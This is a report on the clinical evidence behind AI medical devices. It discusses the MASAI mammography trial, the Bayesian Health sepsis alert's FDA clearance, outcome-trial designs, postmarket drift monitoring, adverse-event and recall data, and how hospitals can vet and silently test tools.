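The MASAI trial shows how large an outcome study of a screening tool has to be. In January, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its main result in the *Lancet* paper *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

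The primary endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are tumors that radiologists missed, and others grew quickly after the scan. This rate is closer than sensitivity to what matters to patients, but it does not measure survival. The paper's full title describes MASAI as a "screening-accuracy trial," and researchers using the August study's categories could reasonably disagree about how to classify it.

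There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The 12% difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, so the trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

MASAI was designed to test only whether AI-supported screening is noticeably worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than the control group's. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher, just within that margin, so the trial met its goal.

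Its accuracy results were clearer. Sensitivity was statistically significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* cites earlier reports of the same trial that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers found at screening by 29%.

Press accounts overstated or misreported the main result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, as if the trial had proved it. AuntMinnieEurope wrote in its headline that AI finds more interval cancers, but its article correctly described the numbers as comparable. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer larger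 ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues reported these counts only descriptively.

If AI finds more cancers at screening but cancers diagnosed afterward do not clearly fall, it may be finding some tumors that would never have caused trouble. Treating those women would harm them for no benefit. The gain in sensitivity for invasive cancers, but not for the earliest, confined kind, is evidence against this, because the confined kind is more often harmless. Only longer follow-up could show whether fewer women die.

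The trial gives good reason to think that AI can save radiologists' time without a large loss of safety in health services where two radiologists read each mammogram. The comparison doesn't apply directly to the United States, where usually only one does.

MASAI also shows the limits of a fixed minimum sample size. To detect a 12% fall in interval cancers at these rates with 80% power, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each arm. A Phase 2 trial of the minimum size, 1,000 women per arm, would average fewer than two interval cancers in each arm.

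### The evidence behind Bayesian Health's sepsis alert

Bayesian Health sells hospital software, developed at Johns Hopkins University, that monitors patients' records and warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis. The FDA cleared the software on 30 April 2026, too late for the August count. Its backers cite an 18% fall in deaths from sepsis, but the study that produced that figure was not randomized.

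The study appeared in 2022 and covered five hospitals that used an earlier deployment of the system, known as TREWS. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This is the 18.7% relative reduction behind the claim. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

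The study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts did not. It had no group treated in hospitals without the software, so it estimates the effect of responding quickly to an alert, not the effect of installing the system.

Even that estimate is uncertain. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients whose alerts went unanswered for more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team. Such a team might also be slow to give antibiotics, and its patients might die more often with or without an alert. Roy Adams, a co-author of the study, told Freethink that the researchers had controlled for as many factors as possible, and they described the result as an association. Randomly assigning some wards to go without alerts would have accounted for factors they could not measure.

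Later accounts were less cautious. 24x7 Magazine, which relied on a Johns Hopkins press release, wrote that the system "is reducing sepsis mortality rates by 18%." Mirugwe calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality" and presents the system as proof that careful validation works. Healthcare Dive included the essential condition, reporting the company's claim that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts in time.

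The FDA cleared the device on different evidence. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* reproduces the agency's public summary, which describes a test on stored records from 7,732 visits to four hospitals. Doctors reviewed the records to decide who had sepsis, and the company checked whether the software would have raised a flag within 24 hours of onset. The clinical section does not report whether the device affected deaths or any other patient outcome.

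The software detected 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%, with a confidence interval of 74.2% to 84.6%. The company had promised in advance that the lower end of that interval would exceed 80%, so the device missed that target. The software correctly raised no flag for 89.5% of patients without sepsis. Of the 1,895 flags it did raise, 221 were correct, or about one in nine.

According to the summary, the "totality of device performance" was enough to show equivalence to the predicate, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. Doctors use ImmunoScore only when they already suspect sepsis, whereas Bayesian Health's software monitors every adult patient. Sepsis is much rarer in that wider group, so a larger share of the alerts can be expected to be false. The argument is reasonable about accuracy, but a hospital cannot tell from the clearance whether so many alerts would help its patients or distract its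 staff.

The case also raises a question about the wording of the three-phase proposal. The 2022 study was prospective, took place at several hospitals, included far more than 2,000 patients and measured deaths. If "trial" can mean a study without random assignment, the 2022 study would meet most of the conditions for Phase 2, but a rule that accepted it would leave the central question about the device unanswered.

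### Objections to outcome trials

Because diagnostic software helps patients only through later treatment, even a large gain in accuracy may prevent few deaths. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, software raises the share of cases found from 80% to 90%, and treatment saves one in ten of those diagnosed. In 10,000 patients, the software finds 50 more cases and prevents five deaths. That benefit matters, but an ordinary trial would have almost no chance of detecting it.

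Critics can fairly conclude that deaths are often the wrong endpoint for a diagnostic tool. If earlier trials have shown that a treatment saves lives, and software finds more people like those in the trials, it may be enough to show that those people get the treatment. This inference fails if the software mostly finds milder disease or if doctors ignore its output. Researchers can check whether doctors ignore it without waiting to count deaths. Han and colleagues describe one trial of a system that identified patients with an irregular heartbeat and a high risk of stroke. The system did not lead to more prescriptions of drugs that prevent strokes, so there was little reason to expect fewer strokes.

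The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* calls for randomized trials large enough to detect a change in deaths, or in deaths and organ failure combined, which gives researchers more events to count. It also asks researchers to state beforehand how the software should help patients and to measure that step directly. Then, if patients do no better, researchers can see whether the software was wrong, the staff ignored it or the treatment came too late to help.

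Another objection is that software changes before a trial can finish. Abulibdeh and colleagues raise it themselves, and ASCO AI in Oncology repeats it. MASAI enrolled its last woman in December 2022 and reported its main result more than three years later, long enough for a company to release several new versions. The delay is much shorter in a trial of a sepsis alert, because most of the relevant outcomes occur within days or weeks.

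A trial of an older version can still be useful after an update. A company can run both versions on the same stored cases and count how often they disagree. If they differ in one case out of 100, much of the trial's evidence still applies for a buyer. If the update doubles the number of alerts, staff may respond differently, and the company should test it again. Abulibdeh and colleagues ask for strict records of each version and agreed triggers for retesting. The FDA's predetermined change control plans, which authorize some updates in advance, could include such triggers.

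The hardest objection to answer is the scale and cost of the trials. A separate 2,000-patient trial for each of the 1,357 authorizations would need 2.7 million participants. The FDA authorized 335 AI devices in 2025, and at that pace new products would require another 670,000 participants a year. These totals are too high because some products have several authorizations, but even half as many participants would strain hospitals and research budgets.

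Small companies would have the most difficulty paying for these trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that grants from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health could support Phase 1. They place Phase 2 after clearance, so a company could pay for it partly from sales. They do not estimate the cost of either phase.

The evidence is mixed on whether only large firms can manage randomized trials. Of the 86 trials that Han and colleagues reviewed, 37 were in gastroenterology, and four groups ran 24 of those. Two of the groups, Medtronic and Fujifilm, are large corporations. The others are Wuhan University and Wision AI, a specialist company that ran six trials. However, most of the gastroenterology trials measured how many growths doctors found during an examination, a result available the same day, and a trial that follows patients for a year costs far more.

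Companies could share the expense of a trial by comparing several similar products with a single control group. Alternatively, once a trial had shown that one product benefits patients, a competitor might only have to show that its own software gives the same results on the same kinds of patients. This would apply the logic of 510(k) clearance, starting from a product with outcome evidence. It would be risky where products monitor different kinds of patients, as Bayesian Health's software and its predicate do.

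Some devices may not need an outcome trial. Risk class is too coarse to identify them, because Class II includes most AI devices, from sepsis alerts to features that sharpen MRI images. A better rule would be based on which decision the output can change, whether a clinician checks the output first, and how badly an error could hurt someone.

For lower-risk imaging tools, Han and colleagues suggest paired studies, in which doctors read the same patients' scans with and without the software. These studies need fewer people because each patient serves as their own comparison. The method does not work for software that finds growths in the bowel, because doctors usually remove a growth when they first see it. That may help explain why gastroenterologists have run so many randomized trials and radiologists so few. Paired studies can measure accuracy, but they cannot show which reading would have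 led to a better outcome, because each patient receives only one course of care.

Mirugwe also points to practical obstacles, including proprietary data and privacy rules that make it hard to gather test cases from many places. In his view, these obstacles justify phasing in requirements and developing new testing methods, but not leaving validation optional.

### Trials built into ordinary care

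Much of the cost of a conventional trial comes from recruiting patients one by one and following them up. Researchers can use other trial designs for software that already runs inside a hospital's record system.

In a cluster trial, researchers randomly assign whole wards or hospitals. This design suits alerts, which can change how staff treat all their patients. A nurse who has learned from the alerts to look for early signs of sepsis will look for them in other patients too. If both trial groups are on the same ward, the difference between them will shrink.

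Randomizing wards instead of individual patients requires a larger trial, because patients on one ward tend to resemble each other and share the same staff. Researchers multiply the usual sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. With 200 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is about three, so a trial that would have needed 6,400 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 8% needs about 19,000. A trial that large is manageable only if staff don't have to interview each patient, for example because the hospital's computers already record who died.

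A stepped-wedge trial is a cluster trial in which every ward eventually gets the software, in a random order. Hospitals may accept this design even if they would refuse to leave half their wards without a promising tool. Critical Care Reviews describes one such trial, SCREEN, which tested electronic sepsis alerts in Saudi hospitals. According to NEJM Clinician, it covered 45 wards and 60,000 adults between 2019 and 2021. The alerts used a simple three-component score and no AI. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were on.

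In this design, more wards have the software late in the trial than early on, so researchers can mistake other changes over time for an effect of the software. SCREEN, for instance, ran through the first waves of Covid-19. Researchers have to adjust for when each patient was treated, and the result depends partly on how well they do it. SCREEN also suggests a tougher test for AI products, which is whether they save more lives than a three-part score that costs almost nothing.

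Record systems can also randomize individual patients. Veeva's *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* describes SEPTIC, a trial with 25,668 patients in four groups. Its factorial design tests prompts to prescribing clinicians and prompts to nurses at the same time. It too relies on simple criteria instead of AI, but a hospital could randomly switch an AI alert on or off for each patient in the same way.

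In a registry-based trial, researchers assign patients at random and take the outcomes from existing records, such as registers of deaths and cancers. This saves money on follow-up and makes it practical to follow many thousands of people for years, as a study of breast cancer deaths would require. The method works best where one register covers the whole population. American patients move between hospitals and insurers, so the records can miss a readmission to a different hospital. Registers also seldom include quality of life or the ability to work.

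Even an efficient trial helps only if researchers choose an outcome that matters to patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies, found three that measured more than accuracy. In one, a cluster-randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the AI group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care. That is promising, but by the August study's definitions, time to antibiotics is a process measure, not a patient outcome.

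A much larger trial now under way at the University of Maryland Medical System has the same limitation. Syfrah (2025) reproduces its registry record. The trial began in February 2026, and the researchers plan to include 150,000 patients at eight hospitals. They are introducing two risk scores in a randomized stepped-wedge design. One score predicts sepsis and the other predicts deterioration, including cardiac arrest and death. The primary endpoint is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after a score rises. The researchers will record deterioration as a secondary outcome, but the trial would not add to the count of three under the August study's rules.

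## Calls for monitoring after a device is on sale

A trial tests a program over a limited period, but hospitals may use it for years while its code, their equipment and their patients change. Abulibdeh and colleagues therefore also want postmarket monitoring, meaning checks on a device's safety and performance after it goes on sale. They ask regulators and health systems to require version records, triggers for re-testing, and checks for drift and bias. Shroff made much the same request and argued that generative AI makes monitoring more important because its outputs are less predictable. Neither proposal specifies how often devices should be checked or how large a fall in accuracy should prompt a new test.

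### How monitoring works

Monitoring begins with a record of which software version produced each output. In *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market*, Yuba and Iwasaki (2023) identified eight disease-detection AI products that their makers had changed after sale and submitted to the FDA again. On average, the next application came 348 days after the previous authorization.

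One of the eight, GI Genius, detects possible growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. Its maker first tested it in a randomized trial of 700 patients. Doctors found growths called adenomas in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. About three months after authorizing that version, the FDA cleared another that worked with Fujifilm's endoscopes, based on a software test using 40 videos. The trial may still be a good guide to how well the newer version works, but a hospital can judge that only if it knows which version it is using.

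The next step is to compare the software's outputs with doctors' eventual diagnoses. Someone has to collect those diagnoses from final radiology reports, biopsies or later admissions and match them to the outputs. Repeating the comparison every month or quarter can reveal drift, a change in a model's performance over time.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, distinguish two reasons a device's performance can change after it goes on sale. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance when a hospital starts treating older patients. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes. For example, a sepsis model may have learned that patients whose doctors order a lactate blood test are often seriously ill. If the hospital begins ordering the test for everyone, an order becomes a weaker sign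 of serious illness.

A hypothetical hospital uses software to flag bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Radiologists also read every scan, so the hospital can check each of the software's outputs against their final report. Between two quarters, the hospital replaces one of its two scanners.

| | Quarter before | Quarter after |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 100 |
| Bleeds the software flagged | 92 | 80 |
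| Scans without a bleed | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| False alarms | 190 | 190 |
| All alerts | 282 | 270 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 80% |

Staff would probably not notice the change in their daily work, because the number of alerts fell by only 4%. The comparison with final reports shows that sensitivity fell by 12 percentage points. Splitting the results by scanner suggests that the new machine explains the drop, because the software caught 46 of 50 bleeds on the old machine and 34 of 50 on the new one. Splitting them by age, sex, race or language can also reveal gaps between groups of patients.

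The hospital also needs a threshold, set in advance, at which someone must act. For example, it could re-test the software whenever sensitivity for a quarter falls below 85%. This rule would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1% of quarters if true sensitivity were still 92%. It would have an 87% chance of catching a drop to 80% within a quarter. Under the same rule, a small hospital with 20 bleeds a quarter would have a false alarm in about 7% of quarters and would miss a drop to 80% in about 41%. Small hospitals would have to pool their results, perhaps through the vendor, or wait longer for an answer.

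Monitoring is harder when nobody checks the patients whom the software clears. If a hospital uses software to choose who gets a scan, a patient wrongly cleared may go home and have a stroke elsewhere, and the hospital may never learn of the miss. A useful alert may also be recorded as a false alarm if staff treat the patient early and sepsis never develops.

### What adverse event reports can detect

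The FDA's main postmarket system relies on reports of individual incidents. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too. The reports go into the public MAUDE database.

This system can reveal obvious failures. Babic and colleagues found two reports that a remote patient-monitoring platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Neither incident led to a severe outcome, but a repeat could have been fatal.

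A missed diagnosis is less likely to reach the database because somebody has to discover it, connect it to the software and decide that it was a malfunction. A program with 90% sensitivity is expected to miss one case in ten, so a single miss does not show that it malfunctioned. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease in each of 100 patients, of whom only 30 turn out to be ill. The program is unreliable, but no single patient's result proves it. They also point out that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, so nobody has a reason to file a report.

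Some missed diagnoses are reported. In January 2019, HeartFlow's software for assessing narrowed arteries gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors discovered the error and sent the patient for an urgent catheterization. The event was reported as an injury, although HeartFlow investigated and attributed the mistake to one of its analysts rather than the software.

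Many reports lack details that would help investigators. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. None gave the location of the event, and about a third gave no date. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Those products are not necessarily unusually dangerous, because MAUDE does not record how often people use a device and some companies may report more diligently than others. Both reports of deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and the family's account did not implicate the device in either case.

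Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The investigation focused on TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery to which its maker added AI in 2021. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including at least ten injuries.

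Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters there was no credible evidence that the system or its AI had caused any injury. The FDA cautions that reports cannot establish cause and that it may receive several about one incident. The counts also don't show whether the rate of problems rose, because calculating a rate requires the number of operations in each period. They do give investigators a reason to look more closely at TruDi, which is the most a reporting system like this can do.

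Babic and colleagues propose supplementing incident reports with quarterly updates from manufacturers. A company would tell the FDA about substantial changes to its training data and any changes in the conditions of use. It would also check whether similar patients received similar results. These updates would cover problems that MAUDE has no category for. However, a company can report only the changes it knows about, and in the scanner example, the vendor might not know that the hospital had bought new equipment.

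### What recalls reveal

In a recall, a company corrects a product or removes it from use, usually voluntarily. The August study did not match its devices to recalls. It relied on *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), for which Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in November 2024.

Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had 182 recall events. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device, so one fault that affected several products could count several times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events, which covered about 935,000 units. Delays or loss of function caused another 44. When the study ended, 108 events were still unresolved, including 20 open for more than three years.

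Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The 43.4% measures how early the recalls came, but Reuters took it to mean that AI devices have twice the recall rate. The figure is also high partly because AI devices are new, and a product cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its fifth year.

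The researchers' survival analysis is a better guide because it accounts for different lengths of follow-up. They estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall within one year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The risk was therefore highest in the first year, though still small.

After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no validation described in their FDA summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They counted tests on stored data as validation, so the result does not show that outcome trials prevent recalls. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and the researchers suggest that investor pressure for fast launches may be one reason.

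Another possible reason is that large public companies make many of the scanners and other machines on the list, which have more parts that can fail. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 903 devices, supports the idea that hardware matters. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, including 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

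Companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. The link was much less certain after Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics. The estimated risk of recall at any given time was then 39% higher for devices whose public documents did not say whether the company had done such a study than for devices with one. The 95% credible interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. They still report an association because they had set a lenient standard, which required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher by any amount.

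The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* repeated a remark by Tinglong Dai, a co-author of the Lee study, that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. The same appears to be true of devices that were never recalled, so the remark does not show that trials would have prevented the recalls.

A recall does not by itself show that patients were harmed, contrary to Ashoo's reading. Lin and colleagues examined 113 recalls of 40 AI devices and attributed 85 to software issues and 26 to physical or patient-related harms. The 26 included hazards that may not have injured anyone, such as scanner noise that could damage hearing. A device with no recalls is not necessarily safe either, since a company may fix a fault through a software update that it does not label as a recall.

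Ren and colleagues also searched manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. Sixteen devices appeared in both MAUDE and the European notices, and companies had recalled eight of them. The researchers recommend a unified surveillance system. Combining the sources could help regulators notice a problem that looks minor in one country. However, a European notice may announce the same correction as an American recall, so the overlap does not show that the notices would have given early warning.

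### Plans for updates

A predetermined change control plan covers changes that a company intends to make. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI. Once FDA authorizes a plan, the company can make the updates it covers without a new application for each one, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The plan must describe the permitted changes, state how the company will test them and what results they must achieve, and assess their benefits and risks, according to the surgical white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*.

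The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity. The company had to test it on patients whose data it had not used for retraining, and check that it was not meaningfully worse than the old version in any subgroup it examined.

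These conditions can stop a company from releasing an update that performs badly on the test data. They would not help detect the drift in the scanner example, because the software there did not change. Detecting that kind of drift requires continued checks in hospitals. FDA draft guidance from 2025 says that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan," as *From Bench to Bedside* notes, but draft guidance does not bind them.

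### The hospital association's reply to the FDA

The FDA had asked for ideas about monitoring almost a year before the August study. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked what people measure in practice, where they get their data, what prompts them to investigate and how they respond when performance falls. The request proposed no new rules, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

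The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations, replied on the last day. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written before the August 2026 study, the association supports monitoring but wants vendors to be responsible for it, in proportion to risk. Some devices would need only periodic re-testing, and others continuous surveillance. Vendors would have to meet standards that include performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed.

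In its letter, the association argues that hospitals often cannot see how a model reaches its output, which makes flaws hard to find. It also says that rural and other safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI, and that many of them have not adopted it. It asks federal agencies to consider providing training, technical help and grants. Money and staff would not solve the statistical problem of too few cases, which is another argument for having vendors pool results. Vendors would still need hospitals to supply the later diagnoses, whoever is accountable for the device.

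Like Babic and colleagues, the American Hospital Association objects that MAUDE sorts events only into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It suggests adding fields for unstable outputs and for differences between the training data and the patients a device is now used on. It also proposes letting companies with detailed monitoring plans seek clearance for several uses of a device in fewer applications. This would reward companies for monitoring, but also let them sell a device for more purposes before the monitoring had produced any results.

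The association wants the FDA to exempt clinical decision support software that falls outside the legal definition of a device, arguing that clinicians review its recommendations themselves. A broad exemption could cover some of the tools that most need checking, as the failure of Epic's sepsis model suggests.

The FDA's staff capacity is another constraint on monitoring. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. Their work had included checking whether models deteriorated over time. A government spokesperson said the agency was still recruiting people with AI expertise.

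### Why monitoring cannot replace a comparative trial

Monitoring has no comparison group, so it can show that a device is as accurate as it was last year but not whether patients do better with it than they would without it. The hospital in the scanner example could fix its software and return sensitivity to 92% and still not know how many bleeds its radiologists would have found on their own.

Tracking deaths before and after a hospital installs a device does not show whether the device saves lives. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 brain bleeds in a year and 30 of those patients die. The next year, with the software, doctors find the same number of serious bleeds and 15 small ones that would have healed unnoticed. Thirty patients die again. The death rate among diagnosed patients has fallen from 30% to 26%, but nobody has lived longer. A trial that randomly assigned patients to scans with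 or without the software and counted deaths among everyone scanned would avoid this error. Other changes that could lower deaths, such as a new stroke unit, would affect both groups.

Hospitals' monitoring records could make such trials cheaper because they already link each device output to a later diagnosis. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA issue time-limited clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. This would give companies a reason to finish their studies after launch, which the three-phase proposal does not. But the rule would have to require a comparison group, or a company could renew its clearance with monitoring data showing only that the device's accuracy had held steady.

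## Advice to clinicians and hospitals on choosing and testing devices

Hospitals are buying AI devices now, and any new federal rule on trials or monitoring could take years. The medical press therefore aimed much of its advice at buyers. Two days after the August study appeared, *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), a digest from the drug-reference app maker epocrates, told clinicians to treat clearance "as a floor, not evidence of patient benefit." Epocrates thinks only health systems can realistically change something soon.

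### What clinicians and the medical press advise

Study co-author Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that radiology practices should ask what the trial's registration number and primary endpoint were, whether the patients in the validation study resemble their own, and who was excluded. He called clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end," and noted that radiologists can look up their own tools in the device list published with the paper.

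Ashoo, an emergency physician, goes further and tells colleagues not to listen to a sales pitch until the vendor has met a list of demands, including validation in the buyer's own patient population, prospective data and patient-centered endpoints. He admits that he used to assume an FDA-cleared product must work. He also compares the 510(k) route to filing paperwork, which is unfair to reviewers who have repeatedly put weak submissions on hold.

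Shroff is milder, telling physicians that asking for prospective evidence is "not redundant" with asking whether the FDA cleared a tool. Shroff also wants health systems to find out what happens when the software makes a wrong recommendation. ASCO AI in Oncology is the most cautious of the group, stressing that the findings do not show that the other devices are unsafe or ineffective. It warns cancer specialists that results from an academic center may not carry over to a community practice, where tumor types, disease stages and other illnesses can differ.

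All of the advisers treat FDA clearance as a minimum. Their agreement adds little independent evidence, because they were all interpreting the same study and none of them tested a device. They disagree about how much more a buyer should demand, and the less demanding advice comes from documents that predate the study.

AMA's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), which the American Medical Association wrote with 21 specialty societies and last updated in February 2026, describes a 510(k) product as "likely safe" but expects physicians who adopt one to vet it carefully. The AMA considers testing only on stored data a reason to ask more questions about a tool, but not necessarily a reason to reject it. The guide also lets a practice judge a tool by its accuracy or its effect on workflow, depending on what the practice wants from it. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling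 Adoption* (2026), from an institute that evaluates health technology, argues that evidence requirements should rise with clinical risk without stalling innovation. It recommends comparing autonomous tools with the care patients get today instead of with ideal care.

The softer standard is easier to defend as a purchasing rule, because a hospital that insisted on patient outcomes could choose from only three products, by the August count. Even if the hospital asked only for a trial number, vendors could supply one for just three of the 1,059 radiology devices. A missing number should not rule a product out, but it means the hospital will have to gather some evidence itself. Hospitals will probably learn more from the questions about patients and exclusions, since most vendors have at least tested their software on patients' scans.

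### Keeping a list of permitted tools

In one sentence of their study, Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest that health systems create "institutional AI formularies" to vet tools against local standards and track their performance. A drug formulary is the list of medicines that a hospital's committee has approved for use, and an AI formulary would be a similar list for software.

Large health systems already have committees that could run a formulary for AI devices. Wicklund (2025), writing for HealthLeaders, found that these committees typically examine a new tool's cost, usability, effect on workflow and return on investment. A formulary would add a standing record of the clinical evidence and cover the whole institution. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (2026), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues warn that when departments buy AI separately, nobody has a clear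 view of the risks across the organization. They add that courts may hold an institution liable for negligent implementation or oversight, which gives hospitals another reason to keep good records.

A useful entry would name the exact version, the patients and purposes it covers, the clinician responsible for it and the date its approval lapses. The exact software matters even when two cleared products do the same job. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, notes that clearance does not establish that two such products agree. A hospital that switched vendors during a patient's follow-up could mistake a difference between the products for a change in the disease.

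The main objection to formularies is that committees are slow. In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) of Boston Children's Hospital write that physicians are adopting generative AI faster than health systems can evaluate it. They want hospitals to combine speed with open governance. If a committee needs a year to approve anything, some staff will probably use unapproved tools in the meantime. A short review for low-risk software would help and would leave the committee more time for tools that can change a patient's treatment.

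### One imaging tool, from sales pitch to withdrawal

Suppose a hospital is considering software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologists' queue. The hospital and its figures are invented. According to the AMA guide, stand-alone triage software like this only sorts cases and sends notifications. It does not mark the image or make a diagnosis, so a radiologist still has to read every X-ray.

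In *The AI purchase your practice cannot evaluate (and what to check)*, Chauhan (2026) advises buyers to get a device's FDA submission number and compare its authorized use word for word with the marketing material. Chauhan, a family physician and former telehealth executive, says the two differ very often. His article came out three weeks after the August study but does not mention it.

In this case the wording matches. The vendor never registered a trial, so it has no trial number, but it provides its full validation report. The test used 1,000 stored X-rays from two university hospitals, and 300 of them showed a collapsed lung. Sensitivity was 90% and specificity 95%. The vendor excluded X-rays taken at the bedside with portable machines.

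#### Why a lower disease rate means more false alarms

In the vendor's test, 30% of the X-rays showed a collapsed lung. At the hospital, the figure is 2%. Even if the software is exactly as accurate there, a much smaller share of its alerts will be correct. That share is

(sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

where p is the proportion of X-rays that show the disease. The table gives the results for 10,000 X-rays in the vendor's test set, the hospital and an outpatient clinic that the hospital also runs.

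| | Vendor's test | Hospital | Outpatient clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a collapsed lung | 30% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Correct alerts | 2,700 | 180 | 36 |
| False alarms | 350 | 490 | 498 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 89% | 27% | 7% |

The number of false alarms rises only modestly from left to right, while the number of correct alerts falls from 2,700 to 36. Staff at the clinic would see about 14 false alarms for every real case and might reasonably stop paying attention.

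Chauhan makes the same argument using the example of a model built where 20% of patients deteriorate and then used where 4% do. His claim that staff would face five times as many false alarms as they could properly deal with does not follow from those rates. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, for example, false alarms per 1,000 patients would rise from 80 to 96 and correct alerts would fall from 160 to 32, so there would be six times as many false alarms for each correct alert.

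Chauhan also distinguishes discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk, from calibration, which is whether a predicted 20% risk means that 20 in 100 such patients fall ill. He says discrimination tends to hold up in new places, while calibration seldom does without local adjustment. His point about calibration is good advice for buyers, but his claim about discrimination is less dependable, as the poor score of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan suggests.

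#### The silent trial

Next, the hospital runs a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the software processes live cases but no one sees its output. This tests the software on the hospital's own machines and mix of patients without affecting anyone's care.

Hospitals have done this with real products. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how researchers in Britain's National Health Service ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode, reviewed its outputs afterward and used the results to choose its settings. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent test of a model that predicts length of stay at a children's hospital. The test covered 1,052 admissions, and the researchers totaled the results by month.

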